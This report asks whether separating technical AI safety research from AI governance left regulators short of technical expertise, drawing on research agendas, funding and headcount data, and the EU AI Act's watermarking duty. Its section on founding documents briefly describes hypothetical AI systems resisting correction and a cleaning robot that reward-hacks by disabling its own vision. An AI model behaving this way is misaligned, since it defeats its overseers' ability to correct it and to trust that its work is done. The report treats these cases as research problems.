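# Did Separating AI Safety Research from AI Governance Leave Policymakers Short of Technical Expertise?

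## What was separated, and what do the critics say followed?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Since the mid-2010s, most people in the field have either looked for ways to build AI systems that do what their designers want or studied the laws, agencies and international agreements through which governments might control what companies build. One criticism is roughly that these two groups had too little to do with each other, so when governments began to write AI rules in the 2020s, the tests and measurements those rules relied on barely existed, and few officials could judge a technical claim on their own. Different people have made different parts of this argument.

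### The terms

Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems themselves behave safely. Their work includes alignment research, which is work on making a system pursue the goals people intend. For example, they might look for a way to stop a cleaning robot from hiding a mess instead of removing it. AI governance means the processes and institutions through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI, and the study of them. It includes the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that puts heavier duties on riskier systems, and a political scientist's research on whether the EU can enforce that law.

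Some work falls between these two. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel and Bucknall, 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. Such work can show where intervention is needed, help judge whether a proposed measure would be effective, and provide ways to enforce it. It often requires the same skills as alignment research, but alignment researchers aim to build a better system, while technical governance researchers aim to enable a regulator, an auditor or a foreign government to act.

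In this report, a model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, used to inform a decision about risk. One example is adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The AI Act requires developers to run and document such evaluations on general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. These are roughly the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

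Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the tools and staff that AI rules presuppose, quotes the article of the EU's AI Act that sets one. If a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train (ten trillion trillion operations), the EU presumes that it has "high impact capabilities", and the developer must notify the European Commission.

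Verification means checking that a developer or state has done what it claims or promised. For example, an auditor might verify a company's claim that it trained its model on a particular data set.

Government technical capacity is the staff, access, equipment and money that let a government judge technical claims for itself. A ministry that can only read a developer's summary of a safety test, and can't rerun the test on its own machines, has very little of it.

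The separation divided AI safety work into a technical track and a policy track, with few people working between them. How deep the division went is disputed.

### Three founding documents

On 23 December 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, released a technical research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). MIRI introduced it in a post, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda is about superintelligence, meaning systems smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Soares and Fallenstein expect such a system, by default, to acquire resources that people are using and to resist attempts to correct it. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they propose six research topics that might help someone build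 an aligned system.

Four of the topics concern reliable design: how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself, what makes an action the best one available, how to reason well with limited powers of deduction, and how to reason about agents more intelligent than the reasoner. Another is tolerance of human error, illustrated by a toy problem in which an agent should shut down when someone presses a button but have no motive to cause or prevent the press. The last is value learning, which means getting a system to learn what its operators want when nobody can write it all down. MIRI later listed the agenda under the title *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and this line of work is still called "agent foundations".

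The agenda has no section on law or policy. Soares and Fallenstein warn in passing that operators with total control over a superintelligence would present an extraordinary moral hazard, and that development teams might have reason to cut corners, but they don't make either worry a research topic.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supports research on robust and beneficial AI, backed a much broader document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015. The document grew out of a 2015 conference, and more than 8,000 people signed the accompanying open letter. It covers economics, law and ethics as well as computer science. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark ask who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone, and whether a ban on autonomous weapons could be enforced. They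 propose criteria for judging any AI policy, starting with "verifiability of compliance" and enforceability. They also write that governments will have to decide how to use the relevant expertise, perhaps through a standing panel, and mention a proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission in the United States.

This document's section headed "Verification" is about mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, while checking whether anyone complies with a rule appears only among the policy criteria. The economics, law and ethics are all in the half on short-term priorities. The half on long-term priorities, which deals with AI that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, has four headings (verification, validity, security and control), all technical.

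The third document came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, which they define as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design of AI systems. They illustrate five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean.
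- Reward hacking: it switches off its own vision, since a robot that sees no mess earns full marks for tidiness.
- Scalable oversight: it must tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone, though it can ask people only now and then.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with mopping strategies, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

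For each problem it covers, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests experiments that a machine learning researcher could start immediately. Its introduction expresses strong support for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but the paper discusses another class of problem. Policy appears again near the end as one of six related topics, where the question is how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning.

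The charge that the founders left policy aside therefore fits MIRI's agenda well. It fits Amodei and colleagues only in that they named the subject and left it to others. It fits Russell and colleagues only for the long-term half of their list.

### The critique in five claims

1. Technical and policy work on AI safety were separated. The bluntest statement comes from a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, *Sociotechnical AI safety*. The speaker told colleagues that almost all of what they usually call technical work falls outside the effort to support governance, and that much more of it should support governance. He or she added that, as far as the speaker could tell, nobody in the safety community really understood the researchers who work on fairness, accountability and AI ethics, although those researchers had relevant expertise. Bucknall, in *An Overview of Technical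 AI Governance*, speaks more mildly of "some amount of disconnect between policy aspirations and technical reality", and thinks it has narrowed in recent years. That is a slightly different complaint. Policymakers can misjudge what technology allows even where technical and policy researchers talk to each other every day. MIRI's own history shows how far one organisation moved from one track to the other. MIRI concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy alignment research from 2017 to 2020. In 2024 it made public communication and policy change its top priority, and the reason it gave in MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) was growing pessimism that anyone would solve alignment in time.

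2. Governance needs technical work that neither track was doing. An early version of this claim appeared in November 2020, when the AI researcher Andrew Critch posted a long survey of research areas, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). His reasoning starts from how rules come about. Legislators and professional bodies rarely demand what looks impossible. If the technique that would satisfy a demand is ten years of research away, a large company can plausibly say that nobody could comply. If it is one year away, or already published, that excuse becomes harder to sustain. Critch concludes that computer scientists should anticipate "governance demands" (social and political pressure on AI developers to produce or avoid certain effects) and start on solutions before the demands arrive. Reuel, Soder and colleagues make the same claim from the other end,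 by comparing rules already on paper in the EU, the United States and China with the methods available to carry them out. They judge many of the necessary tools to be underdeveloped or missing. They also note that some research already exists on most of the topics they list, so "neither track was doing" should read "too few people were doing".

3. That work therefore started late. Critch's version is a warning made in advance. Reuel and colleagues describe the state of affairs in 2024, when, for example, they found no method for verifying whether someone was training a large model. A missing tool is weak evidence of a late start, however, because the tool may simply be hard to build. Bucknall's favourite example of the disconnect is watermarking, the embedding of a machine-readable signal in AI output so that others can recognise it. Policymakers were enthusiastic about it a few years ago,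 and he says it remains uncertain whether anyone can build a watermark that a determined opponent cannot remove. An earlier start might have revealed that sooner without producing the watermark. There was also little lawmaking to prepare for when the founding documents came out: Reuel and colleagues cite a count of AI-related laws across 128 countries that stood at one in 2016 and at 28 in 2023.

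Critch also scored how neglected each research area was in 2015, though he says the scores are entirely subjective. Three areas that he ties to governance demands scored 7 or 8 out of 10: fairness, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and computational social choice (roughly, methods for combining many people's preferences into one decision). Two problems from Amodei and colleagues' list scored lower, side effects at 6 and robustness to distributional shift at 5. That pattern fits the critique, but he gave the highest score, 9, to agent foundations, MIRI's own subject, which suggests that nearly every area was short of people.

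4. Policymakers lacked expertise when they began to make rules. Reuel and colleagues state this most directly, and they are candid about the support for it, writing that there is "little empirical evidence" on how prepared governments are. What they offer is a figure for the United States, published in 2017: fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government, while over 65% went to the private sector and more than 25% stayed in academia. They add that observers in Britain and Germany have voiced similar worries about recruitment. The figure shows a thin supply of new doctorates. It says less about the shortage itself, since an agency might get by with a few dozen specialists and might hire them in mid-career. Regulators can also lean on outside auditors and standard-setting bodies, but the paper describes the auditors as too few and the standard-setters as heavily dependent on the industry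 whose duties they help to define.

5. This was costly. Here the language turns conditional. According to Reuel and colleagues, gaps in tools and talent "might" weaken governments' ability to reduce risks, and could even make regulation counterproductive. A badly designed registration or approval scheme could fail to make products safe, burden researchers and favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. Their one worked example comes from aviation. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully grasp the risks of MCAS, the flight software implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. The software received a low-risk classification by mistake and so escaped closer scrutiny. The authors say that limited resources and pressure from industry also contributed. The case shows that a regulator's ignorance can kill people. It cannot show how much harm, if any, the same weakness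 has done in AI.

No single author appears to make all five claims and also blame the agendas of 2014 to 2016 for the outcome. Reuel and colleagues discuss AI and machine learning researchers in general, a far larger group than technical safety researchers, and do not mention the early agendas as a cause. Critch does criticise alignment research as narrow because it usually considers one person or institution and one AI system. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report he worked on, observes that MIRI's agenda does not directly address systems that serve several stakeholders. This objection concerns the choice of technical problems, not government staffing.

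Others have criticised the founding documents or the culture around them on different grounds. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 problems with real cases to find what the original framework leaves out. Casper comes closest to blaming the technical framing itself. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, he urges the field to see safety as an "ongoing, unsexy struggle" rather than a technical alignment problem. He is criticising a way of thinking, particularly the belief that at some critical moment humanity will either secure a safe future or fail to.

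The full causal argument has to be pieced together from writers who were making other points. Critch explains why early technical work would help later rules, and Reuel and colleagues report that tools and staff were in short supply when the rules came. To conclude that the separation caused the shortage, one must also assume that closer contact between the two tracks would have drawn people into evaluation, compute accounting and verification sooner, and put more of them into government.

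## How separate were technical and policy researchers before 2023?

Technical and policy research can be separated in the institutions that employ and fund researchers, in the topics they write about, or in the people who do the work, and one kind of separation doesn't imply the others. A university centre can employ computer scientists and lawyers who never work together, and an alignment researcher can sign a policy report and then return to alignment work. The separation between people matters most for the argument about government expertise, because a regulator that wants to test a frontier model needs staff who can run the test and also know what the rules require. It can't hire them if hardly anyone has learned to do both.

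### Institutions

The first large fund for AI safety research paid for both technical and policy work. In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to a grants programme run by the Future of Life Institute. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Musk advised, said most of the money would go to direct technical research and the rest to work involving economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015). The first round gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

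The projects included both technical and policy work. One team wanted to build toy models of AI agents that don't resist correction. Another planned to model how people might build superintelligence and estimate how much a government requirement for safety measures would help. A third proposed a one-day summit on AI and jobs, in Washington so that policymakers would come. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to fund more proposals. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) lists among the winners a study of how to keep AI-driven weapons under meaningful human control and a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy.

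A spreadsheet of budgets across the field from 2014 to 2017 lists 33 grants from this programme, 21 of which its compiler classed as technical. Those 21 account for about $1.25 million of the $2.25 million that the 33 projects had for 2016. Half of the other million went to the Oxford-Cambridge centre, and without that award the technical share would have been about 71% rather than 56%. Across the whole field, including company teams and MIRI, the spreadsheet puts technical work at about $4.65 million of roughly $6.5 million in 2016, and strategy research at about $1.5 million. These figures are rough, because the compiler marked several entries as guesses and some of the sorting is debatable (a project on building ethics into AI counts as ethics rather than technical work). Still, technical work received most of the money and policy research received a substantial share.

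The new centre was supposed to mix disciplines. In the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose institute shared the award, promised the largest group anywhere of "computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers, and policy analysts working together". He was describing plans for a grant he had won, so his promise is weak evidence of what happened afterwards. But his Future of Humanity Institute later housed both alignment researchers and a programme on AI governance, and OpenAI had a safety team and a policy team. MIRI left policy out of its own agenda, but even it hosted the grant to AI Impacts, a project that studied when advanced AI might arrive and what that should mean for policy.

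In another winning project, the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, wanted to hold workshops to address this separation. According to the Future of Life Institute's project summary, researchers on safe and ethical machines were "often unaware of efforts in complementary fields", so they missed gaps in their own work and repeated other people's. The center had a reason to describe researchers as separated, since it was asking for money to bring them together. Law and policy were also only some of the many disciplines its complaint covered.

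Two details of the 2015 round suggest why shared funding did less for government than one might expect. Open Philanthropy saw a risk that the grant would draw more attention to the field and bring on "counterproductive regulation", so it was not trying to train regulators, although it expected the grant to reduce that risk on balance. It also noticed that deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, was somewhat under-represented among the winning projects. Reviewers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Much of the technical work that policy researchers might have learned from was therefore about systems quite unlike the ones governments later had to regulate.

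The division between technical and policy researchers became sharper as the field grew. By 2021 the same funder divided its AI grants into alignment and governance, with a separate lead for governance. By 2022 AGI Safety Fundamentals, a widely used introductory course, offered separate curricula on the two subjects. Such divisions are ordinary administration, and a student could take both curricula, but newcomers had to start by choosing a track.

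### Topics

The topics didn't stay apart for long after the founding agendas. Four works published between 2018 and 2021 brought technical matter into policy writing.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018 by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors, examined how criminals, terrorists and states might use AI to attack computers, people and political life, for example by automating fraudulent emails tailored to each victim. Its first recommendation was that policymakers collaborate closely with technical researchers. Its technical content came largely from computer security. It suggested that AI developers try red teaming (adversarial testing of their own systems), formal verification, rules for disclosing vulnerabilities responsibly, and more secure hardware. The co-authors included Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had written "Concrete Problems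 in AI Safety" with four others less than two years earlier.

Later in 2018 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at the Future of Humanity Institute, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which had three main parts: the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and ideal governance. In the first part he asked how to measure progress in AI and the inputs that drive it, how to forecast that progress, and how hard and costly safety would be. Governance researchers can't answer these questions without help from people who build or measure AI systems. OpenAI's "AI and Compute", a tally of training compute published the same year, answered a small part of them.

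Brundage and Avin also led the most technical of the four, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), with nearly sixty authors from about thirty organisations. Its subject is how a developer can make claims about safety or privacy that outsiders are able to check. The authors went through ten mechanisms:

- Institutional: outside audits, red-team exercises, bounties for people who find bias or safety flaws, and sharing of incident reports.
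- Software: audit trails, interpretability, and machine learning that protects private data.
- Hardware: security features for AI chips, precise measurement of the compute that a project uses, and more computing power for academics.

Several items on that list resemble duties later set out in the EU's AI Act, and chip security and compute measurement are now central to technical AI governance.

In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have once in use, since ordinary lawmaking is too slow to keep up. They also outlined pilot projects that an agency could start with. Their proposal was close to a plan for government technical capacity, two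 years before Britain set up the first AI safety institute.

People working on AI safety did think about the technical needs of policy from 2018 onward, so the strong version of the complaint is false for that period. But while the four works list mechanisms, pose questions and recommend investment, none of them provides a finished test, counting rule or checking device that an official could use.

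Some people still thought in 2025 that the technical side paid governance too little attention. A user of LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers post much of their work, asked why the site did not focus far more on AI governance and public outreach. Another user disagreed, guessing that about 15% of all submissions already dealt with those topics, which would roughly tie them with technical alignment as the site's most popular category. That user then checked about thirty posts tagged "AI" and counted 34% as clearly relevant to governance and another 12% as possibly relevant. The original poster looked at the titles in the same sample and counted only 12 to 15%.

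Both counts are correct by their own criteria. One included any post with a bearing on AI policy, and the other included only posts about policy. Any estimate of how neglected governance was has the same ambiguity, since a long post on chip exports or dangerous capabilities can be counted as governance or not. The counting also dates from 2025, when governance was already a much larger subject than in 2020.

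One commenter thought that the users most interested in policy had left for campaign groups such as PauseAI. Another pointed out that many people who write about AI policy publish on Substack and don't repost on the forum. When someone suggested a separate forum for policy, the original poster objected to the siloing and asked what good policy would be if it did not reflect the technical reality of what it regulates.

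### People

The best-known headcount from the period comes from *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI* (Hilton, 2023), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Hilton estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI-related catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters did technical safety research, and the rest did strategy and governance research or advocacy.

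He reached this in three ways, by estimating staff at each organisation in the AI Watch database, adapting an earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, and adapting a list of organisations by Stephen McAleese. All figures are full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one.

| Hilton's starting point | Technical safety (90% interval) | Governance and strategy (90% interval) | Technical share |
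|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) | 56% |
| Leech's estimate | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) | 85% |
| McAleese's list | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) | 77% |

Hilton combined the three estimates with a geometric mean, the cube root of their product. Applied to the averages in the table, this gives about 312 technical and 107 governance workers, or roughly 400 people, three quarters of them technical. The familiar "three to one" ratio is therefore a compromise between one method that gives nearly equal numbers and another that gives almost six to one. Hilton spent about two days on the estimate, calls it highly subjective, and gives an interval of 2 to 2,357 for people in complementary roles. His earlier version had 300 people, two thirds of them technical, and he says the increase came from a better estimate rather than new recruits.

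McAleese's figures for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. A reader who checked each organisation thought the non-technical figure should be nearer 55, which would make the field about 85% technical. McAleese corrected several entries, but his non-technical total stayed near 100. In September 2025 he published an update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, with about 600 technical workers at 67 active organisations and 500 non-technical workers at 49. On those numbers, the technical share had fallen to about 55% within three years. Non-technical growth sped up around 2023, which fits the surge in government interest. The number of researchers using the "AI governance" label on Google Scholar also rose, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

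Some of the change may come from a longer list of organisations. McAleese worked from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and calls each final number an intuitive guess. A commenter found one organisation listed twice, once with 10 workers and once with 40. His figures for before 2022 are less reliable, because the new model assumes each organisation has had its present size since it was founded. One commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a later guide, puts the number of people working on alignment and control at "probably around 1,000", compared with McAleese's 600.

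These counts show that few people worked on policy. In 2022 perhaps a hundred or so people in the world worked full time on governing AI with catastrophic risk in mind, including campaigners. The counts don't show how separate these people were from technical researchers, because a field that is three quarters technical can still be well mixed. The counting method also hides the people who matter here, those who could bring technical expertise to policy. Hilton used Leech's and McAleese's lists of organisations and classified each whole organisation as technical or governance, so a machine learning engineer who advised legislators from a technical lab would have been counted as technical. Hilton also excluded work on AI ethics that bears on existential risk only indirectly, so a specialist in auditing algorithms for bias, who may know more about inspecting a company's model than most alignment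 researchers do, might not be counted at all.

People at the time disagreed about why the policy side was small. In 2022 a doctoral student who had studied AI before turning to criminal law published *The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding* on a forum for effective altruists, whose movement provided much of the field's funding. The student argued that most grants, scholarships and fellowships required or strongly preferred technical projects, and that a grantmaker with a technical background might not see why research on trade secret law mattered to AI safety. The student also argued that because legal change is slow, work on laws that society might need in fifty years had to start now. As a practical reason to care about such work, the student cited their own research, which found that companies selling faulty AI systems to the justice system often knew how to fix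 them but left them unfixed because that was faster and cheaper.

Someone replied by questioning whether money was the obstacle, since Open Philanthropy had a specialist programme officer for AI governance and had already given over $80 million in governance grants, and two other funds had staff with non-technical backgrounds. The student partly conceded and suggested that talent might be the main bottleneck, adding that plenty of lawyers at law conferences were interested in governance but few worked on long-term risk. If that is right, funders could not close the gap simply by moving money from one track to the other, because someone first had to recruit and train people. There was little training for anyone who wanted to combine the two tracks. According to one guide to careers in technical governance, people often believed they had to choose between technical alignment work and non-technical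 governance work, and there was no streamlined route into most of the jobs in between.

The author lists of the four works from 2018 to 2021 offer a second way to look for these people. Brundage and Avin led both of the large reports. Dafoe and Clark signed both, and Dafoe also wrote the governance agenda, while Clark later wrote the monitoring proposal with Whittlestone. Brundage moved from Oxford to OpenAI between the two reports, and Clark moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before the monitoring proposal, so barriers between institutions did not keep the number of such people low. Many others contributed a section or a signature, including leading machine learning researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, but these four people appear repeatedly. The sample is small and was chosen because the works combined technical and policy research, so a full map of co-authorship might find other people who worked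 across both fields.

It does agree with the one available estimate of how many people did technical governance work as their main job with large-scale AI risks in mind, which is 8 to 15 full-time workers. That equals 2 to 4% of Hilton's 400. The person who passed on the estimate added that significantly more people did similar work for other reasons, such as securing chips or writing technical standards. A government could have hired from that wider group, if it knew what to ask them for.

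## What technical work do AI rules need, and who began to do it?

The estimate of 8 to 15 full-time workers comes from the 2022 guide to careers in technical governance. Most of the guide lists jobs that fall between alignment research and non-technical policy work.

Engineers, for example, could build equipment that makes rules enforceable. The author's speculative examples include devices on network switches that identify unusually large training runs, chips that count their computations, and software that looks for secret data centres in satellite images. Security specialists could prevent the theft of trained models, which would also give companies less reason to rush a release for fear that a thief will release the model first. Forecasters could help legislators decide how much training compute should trigger a rule, and others could turn safety research into technical standards that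 laws could cite. The author compares this work to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency needs a broad range of equipment to check that countries are complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The original list had no separate heading for model evaluations. A later update added them, among the categories that the first version had missed or under-emphasised. So even a 2022 attempt to map the work between the two tracks gave little space to a method that the EU wrote into law two years later.

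### Rules that took a tool for granted

Reuel and colleagues started from the rules instead. They read five government texts and asked what technique each requirement presupposed:

- the EU's AI Act
- the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of principles from October 2022
- US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025
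- China's 2021 provisions on algorithms that recommend content
- China's 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", its term for deepfakes and other AI-generated content

They sorted the requirements by the part of an AI system each concerns: training data, compute, the model, or its output. In every category, they found rules that required more than the available techniques could do.

The European and American rules on training compute rely on developers to report their own training runs. A developer can count its own operations, so the paper accepts that developers can comply. The lack of a method for detecting large training runs matters only when a company fails to report one.

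The executive order also told developers of the most powerful models to report who held the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and what they did to protect those weights. Researchers had proposed ways to deter leaks, such as a hidden mark that would trace a copy back to whoever released it. Reuel and colleagues considered these ideas underexplored and not ready for use.

The order called for standards for labelling and detecting synthetic content. By 2024 researchers had made significant progress on watermarks, but they still found it very hard to detect AI-generated text, images or sound without them. A watermarking rule therefore covers only the output of companies that obey it, and a fraudster can avoid it by using an unmarked model.

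The AI Act requires the data sets used to develop high-risk systems to have "appropriate statistical properties", with particular attention to bias. Engineers can't check for bias without a definition of fairness, and no definition is generally accepted.

Engineering alone could close only some of these gaps. An engineer can in principle build a device that reports what a chip is doing, but can't settle what counts as a fair hiring algorithm, because competing measures of fairness express different values. China's demand that recommendation algorithms stay oriented towards "mainstream values" depends even more clearly on someone deciding what those values are.

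Much of the research the survey cites on fairness, privacy and the detection of AI-generated text came from specialists outside AI safety. The claim that neither safety nor governance researchers were doing the technical work governance needs is therefore strongest for compute and weakest for data and output, where others were doing it.

Reuel and colleagues were arguing for a position, and they chose examples that illustrate it. Their survey shows gaps under every heading, but it can't show what share of the requirements in the five texts lacked a technique.

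### A map of the missing work

Later in 2024, Reuel and Bucknall, with 31 co-authors, published the research agenda promised in the survey. They say technical AI governance can identify needs for rules, inform choices between rules and enhance regulators' options, and they give examples of each. Someone who follows progress in AI video generation can identify a need for rules on deepfakes before the fakes become common. Someone who understands how developers work can inform a choice between a registration scheme and a disclosure rule. And if auditors could test a model thoroughly with black-box access, which means giving it inputs and reading its outputs without seeing its inner workings, regulators could more easily require outside audits.

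They arrange the open problems on a grid. One side lists capacities, the things that a regulator, auditor or researcher needs to be able to do, and the other lists the parts of AI development they apply to. Assessment is the ability to evaluate AI systems and their effects on society. Access is the ability to interact with a system and obtain relevant data without an unacceptable cost to privacy. Verification here means checking claims about a system, and security means protecting its components from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. Each of these four capacities applies to each part of AI development:

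| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find problematic training data | Tell training apart from other uses of chips | Make evaluations reliable and cheaper | Measure effects on society |
| Access | Let outsiders study data sets without breaching privacy | Provide compute to researchers | Let third parties examine models | Obtain user logs and data |
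| Verification | Check what data a developer used | Check where chips are and what they run | Check claims about a model's properties | Make audits verifiable and identify AI-generated content |
| Security | Prevent extraction of training data | Make chips resist tampering | Prevent theft of models | Detect attacks and build models that resist harmful changes |

The other two capacities apply to all four columns. Operationalisation means turning a principle or legal duty into technical procedures or standards. Ecosystem monitoring means tracking how AI development and its effects change over time. Reuel and Bucknall acknowledge that the six capacities overlap and leave some things out.

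A poorly chosen technical specification can weaken a rule. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia then sold the A800, which complied with the limits but could still perform complex AI tasks. It was a top seller in China until the US government tightened the rules a year later. Officials could enforce the limits, but they needed a better understanding of which properties make a chip useful for AI.

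Reuel and Bucknall also sort the problems in their grid by the reader's background, which shows what kinds of expert could have helped. The seven backgrounds are machine learning theory, applied machine learning, cybersecurity, cryptography, hardware engineering, software engineering, and mathematics and statistics. Checking a chip's location, for instance, is a job for cryptographers and hardware engineers. Closer contact between alignment researchers and policy researchers would have supplied only some of these skills, because few people in the alignment track had the rest.

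### One duty, from wording to engineering

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that supply systems generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as artificial. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as that is technically feasible, allowing for cost, the type of content and the state of the art. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market by then have until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

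The first task is operationalisation, which means turning legal words such as "robust" into terms engineers can build to. In June 2026, two years after EU governments approved the AI Act, independent experts finished doing this for the Act's requirements on marking AI-generated content, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). They concluded that in most cases no single marking technique meets all four requirements, so companies that sign the code must generally use two. One is digitally signed metadata, a label in the file that reveals tampering. The other is an imperceptible watermark within the content. A screenshot of an image loses the label but may keep the watermark.

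Plain text can't carry metadata, so metadata can't back up its watermark. In one common method, the developer uses a secret key to influence the model's choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually has several plausible candidates. At each step, the key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the developer nudges the model towards the "green" half. Unwatermarked text takes about half its tokens from the green half, while watermarked text might take 65%, so anyone with the key can look for the watermark by counting green tokens.

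The same share of green tokens is stronger evidence of a watermark in a longer text. In an unwatermarked text of *n* tokens, the number of green ones has a mean of *n*/2 and a standard deviation of √*n*/2. With 200 tokens, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7. A count of 130 is therefore more than four standard deviations above the mean, and roughly one unwatermarked text in 70,000 would have that many or more by chance. With 40 tokens, the same 65% is 26 green ones, and about one unwatermarked text in 25 would have at least that many, so a teacher who tested short answers this way would soon accuse an innocent pupil.

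The Code requires a watermark on text longer than 200 tokens, though the drafters accept that it may be less reliable at that length than in very long text. To compensate, they let companies restrict the detection tool to verified expert users. Paraphrasing is a harder problem, because it replaces tokens and pushes the share of green tokens back towards half. This is partly why Bucknall questions what policymakers hope to achieve by watermarking text.

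This work falls into several boxes of the grid. The detector belongs under verification, and deciding who may use it belongs under access. The signing keys raise a security problem, because anyone who steals a company's private key can sign false labels in its name. The drafters make an exception for systems that run on a user's own machine, where the company may have no safe way to handle a key. Whether marks reduce deception is a question for assessment, and it could remain unanswered even if a company satisfied every technical measure.

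Companies must also prove that their marks work. They may use a different technique, even a single one, if they can show the authorities that it performs at least as well on recognised benchmarks. Until such benchmarks exist, companies may submit documented tests of their own. The authorities can review these tests, so they need people who can judge them.

Signing is voluntary, and according to the European Commission about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. Companies that do not sign must show national authorities that their own measures are adequate. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a second law firm's comparison, shows that the Commission's guidelines leave them more freedom. The guidelines treat watermarks as one of several possible techniques and do not require two layers.

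This example supports the claim that governance needs technical work of its own, since nothing in the list above would make a model better behaved. It also shows how legislators can act before a tool is finished. They left the details to a later document and tied the duty to what is technically feasible, so the standard can rise as methods improve. Developers of marking techniques, AI companies, academics and civil society groups helped to draft the Code, so much of the relevant knowledge could come from outside both AI safety tracks. The drawbacks were a two-year delay and a duty whose strength is still uncertain.

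### A field with a name

In 2022 people who wanted to do this work had little to join. The careers guide suggested emailing authors and pointed to two possible funders, a centre at Georgetown University that seemed to have little capacity for new projects at the time and a fund that might pay for self-study. Academics also had reason to stay away, because extra work on governance can slow progress towards tenure, as Reuel and colleagues noted in 2024. By then, Reuel and colleagues could point researchers to the Horizon and TechCongress fellowships, which help people move into US policy jobs.

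Regular meetings followed. Bucknall, Soder and colleagues (2025) ran the *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* in Vancouver on 19 July 2025, as part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest conferences. The programme lists more than two dozen papers. The event page for the drinks afterwards, TAIG @ ICML's *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (2025), lists 225 attendees. The think tank interface, where Soder works, explained the purpose in *Technical infrastructure for AI oversight*: policies existed, but regulators and companies often lacked the tools to carry them out.

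A second workshop followed in Seoul in 2026. Its organisers, Soder and Wei, wrote in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* that the field still had no consistent venue of its own, despite growing interest.

FAR.AI, which hosted Bucknall's talk, runs a separate conference in Washington for technical researchers and policymakers. The first, in mid-2025, drew more than 150 people, according to a FAR.AI press release filed under the name of another event, *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). The second, in March 2026, drew over 200, according to its staff's report, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), which includes the heading "Governing AI Requires Tools We Don't Yet Have".

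MIRI now has a Technical Governance Team, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six papers by the team at the Seoul workshop. Most are about how to check what other people's chips or researchers are doing. One, which won a best-paper award, shows that an auditor with enough detail about the original setup can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, even on different hardware.

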